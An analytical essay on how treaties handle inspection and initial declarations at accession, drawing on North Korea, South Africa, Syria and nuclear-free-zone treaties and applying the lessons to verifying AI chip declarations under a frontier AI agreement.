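Several parts of the OECD process don't depend on its subject matter, and other treaties with technical standards could use them.

Self-assessment is probably the easiest part of the OECD process to copy. The candidate does the first round of work, and members get a written statement that they can check and later quote back to the candidate. It suits the OECD because much of what a candidate describes is laws and published policies, which outsiders can read. A state could more easily leave something out of a self-assessment of equipment or stockpiles, so members would need another way to check it.

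Expert opinions are most useful when the question is narrow. A committee can say whether a country requires a licence for a particular activity, but it could defend almost any answer on whether the country has "a sound structure of government". Publishing the opinions would also help. The OECD may release its background reports, but without the final evaluation, which is for the Council only. If a favourable opinion were public, a government that then vetoed the applicant would face more pressure to explain why.

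Members lose little by letting candidates attend meetings without a vote. The candidate learns how the rules work in practice, and the members can see how it behaves. Where members share sensitive information, they would need to exclude candidates from more than the occasional session. They might also want something in return, such as having candidates apply the treaty's main limits provisionally, because a candidate like Indonesia has none of the obligations of membership while it waits.

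Reporting after entry works best if the applicant agrees to it before joining, as OECD candidates do. The two sides can also agree at that stage on who will pay for the evaluations. A treaty could go further than the OECD and penalize a failure to report, for instance by withholding a new member's vote until it submits its reports.

If the OECD adopts a new instrument after a candidate has submitted its Initial Memorandum, the candidate must also assess itself against that instrument. The relevant committee evaluates the self-assessment, or the secretariat can do so if the committee has already given its opinion. Without a similar rule, an agreement in a fast-changing field could admit states under standards its members had already replaced.

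## Accepting inspection before or after joining

The OECD can review most of a candidate's laws from documents. A treaty on weapons or dangerous materials usually needs inspectors as well, and they can't enter a country without its consent. A newcomer can consent before it joins, by the act of joining, or by a deadline afterwards. The timing determines what existing members can still withhold if the newcomer stalls.

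| When the newcomer accepts inspection | Leverage members keep | What it gains at once | If it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Membership itself | Nothing | It stays outside, without the treaty's obligations |
| By joining | Only the remedies for a breach | Full membership | Refusing inspectors is an immediate breach |
| By a later deadline | Diplomatic pressure and any benefits tied to inspection | Full membership, without inspection | It remains a member that nobody can inspect |

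The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its inspection rules in an annex, so a state accepts them by depositing its instrument of accession. Nuclear treaties mostly leave the inspection terms to a separate safeguards agreement between the state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state can therefore belong to a nuclear treaty for years without the agreement that lets inspectors in.

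### The deadline in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no material goes into weapons.

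UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* requires a state that joins now to start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it deposits its instrument of accession. The agreement must enter into force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. But the state becomes a party on the day of deposit, and the treaty sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

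In the meantime, the IAEA can't simply apply its standard rules, because its safeguards document from the 1960s (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) binds a state only once a safeguards agreement is in force, and only as far as that agreement incorporates it.

### North Korea's six years without an agreement

North Korea acceded to the NPT on 12 December 1985. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) notes widespread reports that the Soviet Union had made accession a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered.

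North Korea's safeguards agreement was due by June 1987. The IAEA contributed to the delay by sending the wrong forms, according to Berry's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (1995). The IAEA then gave North Korea another 18 months, and nobody objected, but North Korea missed that deadline too, according to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006).

North Korea had more serious reasons for holding out. It wanted the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and end Team Spirit, an annual military exercise there. It also wanted the right to cancel the safeguards agreement if it thought a nuclear power was being hostile. North Korea was already a party, so it was setting conditions for something it had already promised to do.

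North Korea got much of what it wanted. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and that December South Korea's president said none remained in his country. The United States and South Korea then cancelled the Team Spirit exercise for 1992. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement on 30 January 1992, more than four months after the IAEA's board had approved the text, according to the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992). The agreement entered into force on 10 April, nearly five years late.

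Berry says that negotiations with the Soviet Union also influenced Bush's decision, so these concessions weren't made only to get North Korea's signature. Still, other governments could reasonably conclude that North Korea had gained by delaying.

The delay also gave North Korea time to work without inspectors. Its five-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons, probably began operating in 1986. A 1977 agreement covered only two research facilities, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In 1989 North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor for several weeks. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, later said he suspected the country had extracted much more plutonium during the shutdown than it admitted.

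Other governments knew about the problem by June 1990, when a British minister told Parliament that North Korea was the only party with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement (Hansard (1990)). If the agreement had been in force on time, inspectors could have measured the fuel during the 1989 shutdown. Instead, they had to work out three years later what had happened.

### The first declaration and the crisis

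On 4 May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report, a list of all the nuclear material the agreement covered. North Korea disclosed two larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. It also showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

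Inspectors could test that claim because the make-up of plutonium depends on how long the fuel has been in a reactor. The waste left after separation should also match the plutonium. By July, the inspectors were finding that the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

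The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and might have more than it had declared. The inspectors couldn't tell whether any undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, which would be of little military use, or kilograms, which might be enough for a bomb.

Two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon might have provided the answer. In September 1992 IAEA officials briefly visited one and saw what looked like a one-storey building. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. American satellite images suggested that North Korea had disguised both sites, partly by planting trees.

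North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples there. It said the sites were military and objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. In a paper for the 1995 NPT conference (United Nations, 1995), it still said the sites were exempt from inspection. The IAEA replied that a site's military character didn't exempt it if access was relevant to safeguards. The agreement supports the IAEA, because it allows special inspections when a state's information is inadequate. But it requires consultation first, and if North Korea still refused, the IAEA's board could only demand access and report the refusal.

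The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access on 9 February 1993, and the board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, which requires three months' notice. The board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement on 1 April and reported it to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

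After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. It later claimed a "unique NPT status" in a letter to the Security Council (United Nations 1994) and argued that this limited the inspections it had to accept. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, which made it almost impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history.

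The IAEA suspended technical aid to North Korea on 10 June, and three days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the agency. The United States then proposed sanctions, which North Korea had said would mean war. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter eased the crisis and led to the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors, but it did not have to let the IAEA fully verify its first declaration until much of the reactor construction was complete. Fischer reported estimates that this would take at least five to seven years.

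The IAEA never finished that verification. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and withdrew from the NPT. North Korea in the World's *War, Arms Control, and International Crime* dates the withdrawal to 10 January 2003. In a September 2022 report quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA said it had not had access to any site in the country since April 2009.

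### Parties still without safeguards agreements

Most parties that missed the NPT deadline were much less worrying than North Korea. In late 2019, 10 parties still had not brought their required safeguards agreements into force, according to an IAEA statement. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that three remained as of 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

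This leaves only Equatorial Guinea, which joined the NPT in 1984. The IAEA (2026) lists no safeguards agreement for it, although the IAEA's board approved a text in the year to June 2025.

The last steps can be quick once a government decides to act. Somalia signed its agreement on 23 March 2026, and it entered into force 18 days later (IAEA, 2026). Guinea joined the NPT in 1985 and signed an agreement in 2011, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, but took another 15 years to bring it into force.

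Even with an agreement in force, the IAEA may have little to inspect. States with very small amounts of nuclear material can add a "small quantities protocol", which simplifies their duties. The original version suspended the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify in the country. The IAEA's board revised it in 2005, but 13 states still had the old version in June 2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. Counting agreements in force therefore overstates how many states the IAEA can check.

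Inspection can also stop after decades of membership. The IAEA's director general told its board in June 2026 that the agency had ceased all verification on the ground in Iran that February (IAEA 2026). The European Union insisted that Iran's safeguards agreement was still in force and that Iran had no right to suspend it. Requiring a safeguards agreement before entry to the NPT wouldn't have prevented this problem, because Iran already had one.

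### The Prohibition Treaty's two routes

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, bans nuclear weapons for all its members. It is open to every state, including those that have them. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can eliminate its weapons either before or after joining.

A state that eliminates its weapons first must destroy its whole nuclear-weapon programme before the treaty enters into force for it. It can convert weapons facilities to other uses, but only irreversibly. After joining, it must cooperate with an international authority, which verifies the elimination. It must also start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months of becoming a party. (This route covers states that had weapons after 7 July 2017, so South Africa, which had dismantled its weapons decades earlier, could join under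 the ordinary rules.)

A state that joins before giving up its weapons must immediately take them out of operational use. Within 60 days it must submit a legally binding plan, with deadlines, for eliminating the whole programme. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, and the parties then decide whether to approve it. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties gave such states up to ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years.

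On both routes, verification comes after entry. A state that claims to have destroyed its weapons becomes a party before the authority has confirmed this. A state that joins before destroying its weapons doesn't have to start negotiating its safeguards agreement until it has completed its elimination plan, and then has another 18 months to bring the agreement into force. With the full extension, it could be a party for about 16 years before that happens, though the authority would verify the destruction in the meantime.

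The treaty leaves it to the parties to designate this authority. If they haven't done so when a nuclear-armed state joins, the UN Secretary-General must call a special meeting of the parties. The treaty sets no deadline for that meeting, but the state's plan is due within 60 days, so the state might have to send it to the other parties before there is an authority to negotiate with.

A government might not want to disarm before it has any treaty relationship with the other members. The join-first route removes this serious obstacle by letting it make a binding commitment first. However, the government would receive a party's rights at once, and the treaty gives the other parties no power to expel it if it delayed disarming. No nuclear-armed state has used either route, so there is no evidence of how the plan or its deadlines would work.

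For most states without nuclear weapons, Article 3 sets a tighter safeguards deadline than the NPT does. They must bring an agreement into force within 18 months after the treaty takes effect for them, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The NPT's 18 months run from the start of negotiations, so a state that failed to begin negotiations on time would be in breach but could argue that the 18 months hadn't started.

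The stricter deadline may have helped bring Guinea-Bissau under safeguards. It joined the NPT in 1976 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in June 2022, almost 15 months before its deadline under the Prohibition Treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. But the IAEA was also urging states without agreements to conclude them, so the new deadline may not have been the reason.

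### Tlatelolco's conditions and the waiver

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, made Latin America and the Caribbean a zone free of nuclear weapons. Its original Article 28 set four conditions for entry into force:

- All the eligible states that existed when it opened for signature had to ratify it.
- Outside powers responsible for territories in the zone had to join a protocol covering those territories.
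- Every nuclear-armed power had to join another protocol, promising to respect the zone.
- The states in the zone had to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

This gave cautious governments strong protection, because no state would be bound until its neighbours and the outside powers had made their commitments too. But it also let any one of them delay the treaty. Cuba didn't ratify until October 2002, so without some way around the conditions, the zone would have had no force for more than 35 years.

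The drafters let each state waive some or all of the conditions for itself, through a declaration attached to its ratification. The treaty would then bind that state without its having to wait for the others. Mexico was among the first to do so. By April 1969, 11 states had put the treaty into force among themselves, enough to set up an organisation to oversee it.

States that used the waiver still had to accept inspection. Article 13 required them to start talks with the IAEA within 180 days of ratifying and to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months of the start of talks. The waiver therefore changed inspection from a condition for being bound into an obligation with a deadline. A state could choose either timing, but the treaty's ban applied to it immediately only if it used the waiver.

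Brazil ratified the treaty in 1968 without waiving the conditions, so it could say it had ratified even though the treaty didn't yet bind it. In 1987 its government announced that Brazilian scientists had enriched uranium in a secret programme outside IAEA safeguards. Enrichment itself didn't violate the treaty, but if Brazil had waived the conditions, it would by then have had to give the IAEA access to its nuclear activities.

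The impasse ended after relations between Brazil and its rival Argentina improved. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities and signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. That agreement entered into force in March 1994, and Brazil waived the treaty's remaining conditions in May. Brazil accepted inspection first, but Argentina's willingness to accept the same terms probably mattered more to Brazil than the wording of Article 28.

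### Would preconditions keep out the wrong states?

The main argument against requiring inspection before entry is that the states most worth admitting have the most to lose from it. A country with no reactors gives up little by signing a safeguards agreement, while a country with a secret nuclear programme might have to expose or abandon it. Requiring inspection first could therefore bring in many states that pose little danger and keep out the few that are dangerous.

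Those few would also be harder to hold to account outside the treaty. The IAEA could report North Korea to the Security Council because North Korea had joined the NPT and eventually concluded the required safeguards agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the NPT never required them to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

The case for preconditions is that members may reduce their own defences or sell sensitive equipment to a new party because it has joined, and without inspections they cannot be sure it is complying. In its report on safeguards in 2024, the IAEA said it could draw no conclusion for the three NPT parties that had no safeguards agreement in force at the end of that year. Evidence can also disappear while inspections are delayed. North Korea's reactor ran for years before inspectors could examine it, and a similar delay under an AI agreement could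 leave inspectors unable to establish how a data centre had used its chips.

A calculation shows where the two arguments conflict. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of joining if it must accept inspection first and an 80% chance if it can accept inspection later, and that 70% of states that join on the later terms eventually let inspectors in. Let an inspected member be worth 1 to the others, a state outside the treaty 0, and a member that never accepts inspection *v*. The expected value is 0.4 if inspection is a precondition and 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) if the deadline is later.

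If an uninspected member does no more harm than an outsider (*v* = 0), the later deadline is better, at 0.56. If it does as much harm as an inspected member does good (*v* = -1), the deadline's value falls to 0.32 and the precondition is better. The two options are equal when *v* is about -0.67. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison shows that drafters need to know how much damage a member could do before inspections began, as well as how many states a precondition would deter.

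North Korea's case doesn't clearly favour either timing. If the NPT had made safeguards a condition of entry, the Soviet Union's reported demand that North Korea join would also have been a demand for inspection. North Korea might have accepted inspectors in the 1980s to get the reactors, or it might have stayed out and never promised to accept safeguards on the reactor at Yongbyon.

The later deadline can work when a government wants to prove that it has changed. South Africa's safeguards agreement, for example, entered into force about two months after the country joined the NPT in 1991.

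A precondition must also be defined so that a state can't meet it only on paper. Signing a safeguards agreement would have been a weak test for Guinea, which waited 15 years after signing to bring its agreement into force. An agreement in force would be a better test, but under the old small quantities protocol the IAEA could still have no right to verify anything. For a state with large facilities, members could ask for an accepted initial report and a first inspection before entry. This would give members more assurance but make joining slower and more costly.

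### Middle courses

Provisional application could let inspections start while a government completes its ratification. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it agreed to apply the convention provisionally until it formally took effect for the country. Provisional application shortens the period without inspection, and members can still withhold full membership if the applicant refuses access.

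Such an arrangement can be fragile, as Iran's experience shows. In January 2016 Iran began provisionally applying an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA broader access than an ordinary safeguards agreement. It stopped in February 2021 under a law its parliament had passed. An applicant to a new treaty could also stop provisional application after seeing how the inspectors worked. Members could guard against this by limiting how long provisional application can last and admitting only applicants that have allowed uninterrupted access throughout.

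A treaty can also admit a state but delay some benefits until inspections begin. The NPT does this to some extent, because its parties may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. In 1992 the main nuclear exporters went further and agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the Treaty (2025) still insists that NPT parties withhold nuclear technology from outsiders that don't meet the safeguards conditions. But exporters can relax such a rule for a country they want to trade with, as they did for India in 2008.

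The Agreed Framework also withheld key parts for North Korea's new power reactors until the country complied fully with its safeguards agreement. This gave the other governments some leverage, but North Korea received fuel oil in the meantime, and the inspections that mattered most were years away. A better sequence would release the benefits in smaller portions, each after a specific inspection. The IAEA's suspension of technical aid in 1994 was much less effective, because the aid was evidently worth less to North Korea than keeping inspectors away from the disputed sites.

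A treaty could also automatically suspend some of a member's rights if the member misses the inspection deadline. No government would then have to propose a punishment or win a vote on it. Under the UN Charter, for example, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly finds that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

Under such a rule, North Korea would have lost rights in June 1987, when the IAEA instead gave it more time. The penalty would have been mild, because the NPT gives its parties few rights that others can easily suspend. Suspension could be a harsher penalty under a treaty that provided valuable technology or a regular vote on its rules.

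The wording would have to suspend the member's rights but not its obligations, or a state could escape the treaty's limits by refusing inspection. It would also need an exception for small states that miss the deadline because they lack staff or legal expertise, since they account for most of the late NPT agreements. An independent body could grant that exception for a fixed period, but only after checking that the state had no significant facilities. Without a first inspection, this check would rely largely on the state's own statements and on intelligence from other governments.

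## Declaring weapons, materials or computing power at entry

Inspectors can't tell whether a new party is adding or hiding anything unless they know what it had when it joined. Treaties that control weapons or dangerous materials therefore usually require an initial declaration, the new party's formal statement of the items or activities the treaty controls. Inspectors start with the sites it lists, and compare its totals with what they find there and with the state's later reports.

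A declaration also commits the government to a specific claim. If inspectors later find rockets that aren't on the list, the government can't easily say that nobody asked about them.

### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration is accurate if everything on it is really there in the stated amounts. It is complete if it leaves nothing out.

Inspectors can test the accuracy of a declared list by checking a random sample of its entries. If a state declares 46,000 items and 1% of the entries are false, checking 300 at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

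Those 300 checks would not detect an item the state had left off the list, because inspectors can only draw the sample from that list. To test whether the list is complete, they need other evidence, such as production records, purchases, former employees or, as in North Korea, waste, from which they estimate what the state should have. Even if the totals agree, inspectors can only say how much the state could have left out without their noticing.

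### South Africa's uranium

South Africa made highly enriched uranium for bombs at its Y Plant near Pretoria from 1977 until early 1990. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the weapons programme in late 1989, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015). By the time the country joined the NPT in 1991, it had dismantled its bombs, melted the uranium into ingots and stored the ingots in a safe. It presented them to the IAEA as its initial inventory, which totalled hundreds of kilograms, according to PNNL, an American national laboratory.

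Inspectors routinely weigh and analyse ingots. But the IAEA's member states had also asked it to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, so it had to find out how much uranium the country had ever enriched. The IAEA reported in 1992 that a team of senior safeguards staff met South African officials five times between December 1991 and August 1992 and asked for the plants' old operating and accounting records.

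The calculation is simple in principle. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs in concentrated form. An enrichment plant doesn't create any uranium-235 but only separates it, so whatever went in must be in the product, in the waste or stuck somewhere in the equipment:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in waste − losses

There is so much waste that small errors matter. For every 100 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.01 percentage points in its uranium-235 content changes the estimated amount of uranium-235 by 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

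In their first report, in September 1992, the inspectors noted "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances at the Y Plant and at a larger, semi-commercial plant, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. They didn't mention a weapons programme, because South Africa hadn't yet disclosed its former programme. De Klerk disclosed it in March 1993. The inspectors then examined the flows of material more thoroughly, and by that September they could conclude that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the Y Plant could have produced.

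The Y Plant had operating problems and made less weapon-grade uranium than its builders intended. An estimate based on the plant's design could therefore have suggested that uranium was missing when the plant had never made it. According to PNNL, inspectors could assess whether South Africa's declaration was complete only because the country had kept 15 years of operating records, against its own rules. A treaty shouldn't rely on such records happening to survive, so it could require applicants to preserve the relevant records from the day they apply.

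### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed many people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It agreed to join under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Under a plan that the United States and Russia had agreed, Syria had one week to list its weapons, instead of the convention's usual 30 days from entry into force. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, set the rest of the timetable. Inspectors were to visit every listed site within 30 days, and Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else by mid-2014. The council adopted this timetable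 before the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken the last of them out of the country by late June 2014, and other states later finished destroying them. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The accelerated schedule therefore removed a large stockpile from a country at war in under a year. Much of it might have stayed there if the members had first insisted on proof that the declaration was complete.

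But the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors began finding gaps in 2014 and eventually listed 26 outstanding issues, of which they had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme.

In July 2020 the executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the outstanding issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the parties suspended several of its rights, including its vote. Bashar al-Assad's government still didn't correct the declaration, so it evidently cared less about losing those rights than about protecting what it was hiding.

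Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit sites, interview the old programme's experts and copy its documents. In August 2025 former experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but the inspectors couldn't visit until the following January, partly for security reasons, and by then the cylinders had gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, according to an earlier OPCW report in the same series.

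In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time they had done so for Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

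The executive council restored Syria's rights in July. Under the 2021 decision, Syria first had to complete all the measures it had been given 90 days to carry out, and in May the OPCW's director-general reported that it hadn't completed any of them. But in November 2025 the parties had authorised the council to act on partial progress. This was probably sensible, because the people now running Syria hadn't made the false declaration and were helping to correct it.

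The work isn't finished. Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by mid-October, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). On 26 November the agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*). Assad's government had also failed to report nuclear material to the IAEA, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

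Inspectors needed about two years to reach a conclusion about South Africa, but they are still working on Syria after more than twelve. Syria had far more sites and a civil war, but the biggest difference was probably that South Africa's government wanted to convince inspectors and had the evidence to do so. In Syria, inspectors made their largest discoveries only after the government changed.

### Declaring chips and declaring their use

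A frontier AI agreement could ask applicants for a compute declaration, which would state how many AI chips the state or its companies hold, of what kind, and where. A stricter version would also cover what the chips are used for. No state has yet joined a treaty by making such a declaration, so the evidence consists of proposals and calculations.

| | Declaration of ownership | Declaration of use |
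|---|---|---|
| Typical contents | Number and model of chips, owner, operator, location | Which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long |
| What others learn | The size of a country's computing capacity and where it is | What its developers are building, and possibly how |
| Question it helps answer | Does the state have chips that nobody is watching? | Is it training a model that the agreement forbids? |

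A declaration of use is normally more sensitive than a list of locations, because checking it can expose a company's code, data and unreleased models. A military might consider the list of locations more sensitive if it included a secret base.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. An agreement that limits training needs both checks, because a state could truthfully describe every job in its known data centres and still break the agreement somewhere else.

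### How a chip registry would work

A registry of chips could resemble a national register of vehicles. Each entry would give a chip's serial number, model, owner, operator and location, and whether it was in use, in storage or retired. The seller and the buyer would both report each sale, so a sale that only one of them reported would stand out.

Inspectors would then check the registry. They could test its accuracy by picking serial numbers from it and asking to see those chips. They could also test its completeness, though only for the buildings they enter, by picking chips there and looking them up in the registry.

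After the first count, inspectors have to make sure the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest security cameras and repeated inspections, which governments could introduce straight away. Another option is to verify a chip's location by having it respond to servers around the world, since the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from that server. This could work without giving inspectors physical access and might disclose only the chip's general location. But it would need new or modified hardware, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

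Operators would keep a second register to declare what their chips had been used for. Scher and Thiergart call this approach "compute accounting". A data centre accounts for enough of its chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that too few are left unexplained for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could check the register by re-running a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust.

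The share of chip-hours that a country can't account for has to be small. A country with 46,000 chips has about 33 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it can account for 98% of them, the remaining 2% equals 920 chips running all month. Poor records of known chips can therefore leave as much doubt as a fairly large hidden cluster.

### Evidence from outside the declaration

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to monitor, while a secret data centre may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so looking only for very large buildings would miss some of the relevant computing power.

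*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply records with mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to places another party considers suspicious). Each of these methods can miss different things.

**Supply records** give an expected total before anyone visits the country. They are weakest for chips that have passed through several owners, and a supplier outside the agreement may not share its records.

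**Power use** can help inspectors find a large site. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that first shipped in 2022, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A thousand of them in one building would use about 1.4 megawatts, enough for more than 1,000 average American homes. That is noticeable, but many ordinary factories use as much. Sixteen chips would need only about 22 kilowatts, so power data will rarely help inspectors find small clusters.

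Baker and colleagues suggest that power meters inside a known data centre could also show whether its power use matches what the declared jobs should have needed. The method has unsolved technical problems, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify jobs from power use alone if a state were trying to disguise them.

Inspections provide the most direct evidence, but inspectors need a reason to choose one building over another. That reason will often be a discrepancy in the supply records or a tip. In Syria, former employees told inspectors about the cylinders near Aleppo. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

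### A gap of 1,000 chips

Suppose an applicant submits its declaration and the admitting body compares it with suppliers' records. The figures in this example are invented, and every chip is an H100.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Deliveries in suppliers' records | 52,000 |
| Documented re-exports | −4,000 |
| Documented retirements | −1,000 |
| **Expected total** | **47,000** |
| Applicant's declaration | 46,000 |
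| **Gap** | **1,000 (2.1%)** |

A gap of 2.1% looks small and could have several innocent explanations. The applicant may have scrapped faulty chips without keeping the paperwork, or some chips may have been in transit on the day of the count. The suppliers' delivery figure could also be wrong, and an error of 1% in it would be 520 chips, more than half the gap.

Still, a thousand missing chips is a lot. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100). The missing chips would be enough for 62 clusters of that size.

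How dangerous the chips are depends largely on whether they can work together. If all 1,000 ran as one cluster at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ calculations in about a month, the most the same proposal would allow for training a model. A single cluster of 16 would need about five years. Separate clusters could cooperate over a network, though probably less efficiently, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

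If the declaration covers only chips in clusters of more than 16, all 1,000 could be in university laboratories and small companies that had no duty to report them. The admitting body would be comparing totals that cover different sets of chips. It could avoid this by asking for a national estimate of the exempt chips alongside the detailed list.

Even if the declared total matched the suppliers' records, the declaration could be incomplete. The applicant might have declared the 47,000 chips in those records but omitted another 3,000 that the records also missed.

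### Refuse, inspect or set a deadline

The admitting body could **refuse** the application until the applicant explains the gap. This keeps all the members' leverage, and it is the right response if the applicant won't answer questions or let inspectors in. But it also leaves the other 46,000 chips outside the agreement, where the members can neither limit nor inspect them. That is a serious drawback if poor paperwork caused the gap.

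It could **inspect** before deciding. The applicant would supply scrapping records and customs documents, and inspectors would visit storage sites and check serial numbers. If the suppliers' records include serial numbers, inspectors can work out which 1,000 chips are missing and who first bought them, which is much more useful than a total. Inspection seems the sensible first step for a gap of this size, provided it has a time limit so that a hostile member can't keep requesting more visits.

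Finally, it could **admit** the applicant and set a deadline for correcting the declaration. The agreement's limits would then immediately apply to the 46,000 known chips. A deadline alone may not be enough, since Syria's government ignored one and accepted the loss of its vote. A stronger penalty would be to count the missing chips as if they were running. If the agreement gave each member a computing allowance, the new member would lose 1,000 chips' worth until it accounted for them. It would then have a reason to find the paperwork, and hiding chips would no longer increase the total computing available to it.

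Members could agree in advance on how large a gap they will tolerate, so that they treat applications from friends and rivals alike. They should probably set the limit as a number of chips rather than a percentage, because a 2% tolerance would let a country with a million chips leave 20,000 unexplained.

### Secrecy

Companies will worry that inspectors or rival governments could learn how many chips they have and what they do with them. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could compromise sensitive information, and they would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months. They also favour technology that lets inspectors confirm a fact about a computing job without seeing the underlying code or data. Much of this technology isn't ready, and Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the chip-based methods and monitoring devices until researchers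 make substantial progress.

A declaration of ownership is easier to keep confidential. The applicant could give the full registry to the inspectorate and only national totals to the other members. If it didn't trust the inspectorate either, it could keep the registry sealed and deposit a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that anyone can recompute from the entry and that changes if the entry does. Inspectors would choose some fingerprints, the applicant would reveal those entries, and inspectors would recompute the codes to check for later edits. This would detect changes to the list, but not chips that were never on it.

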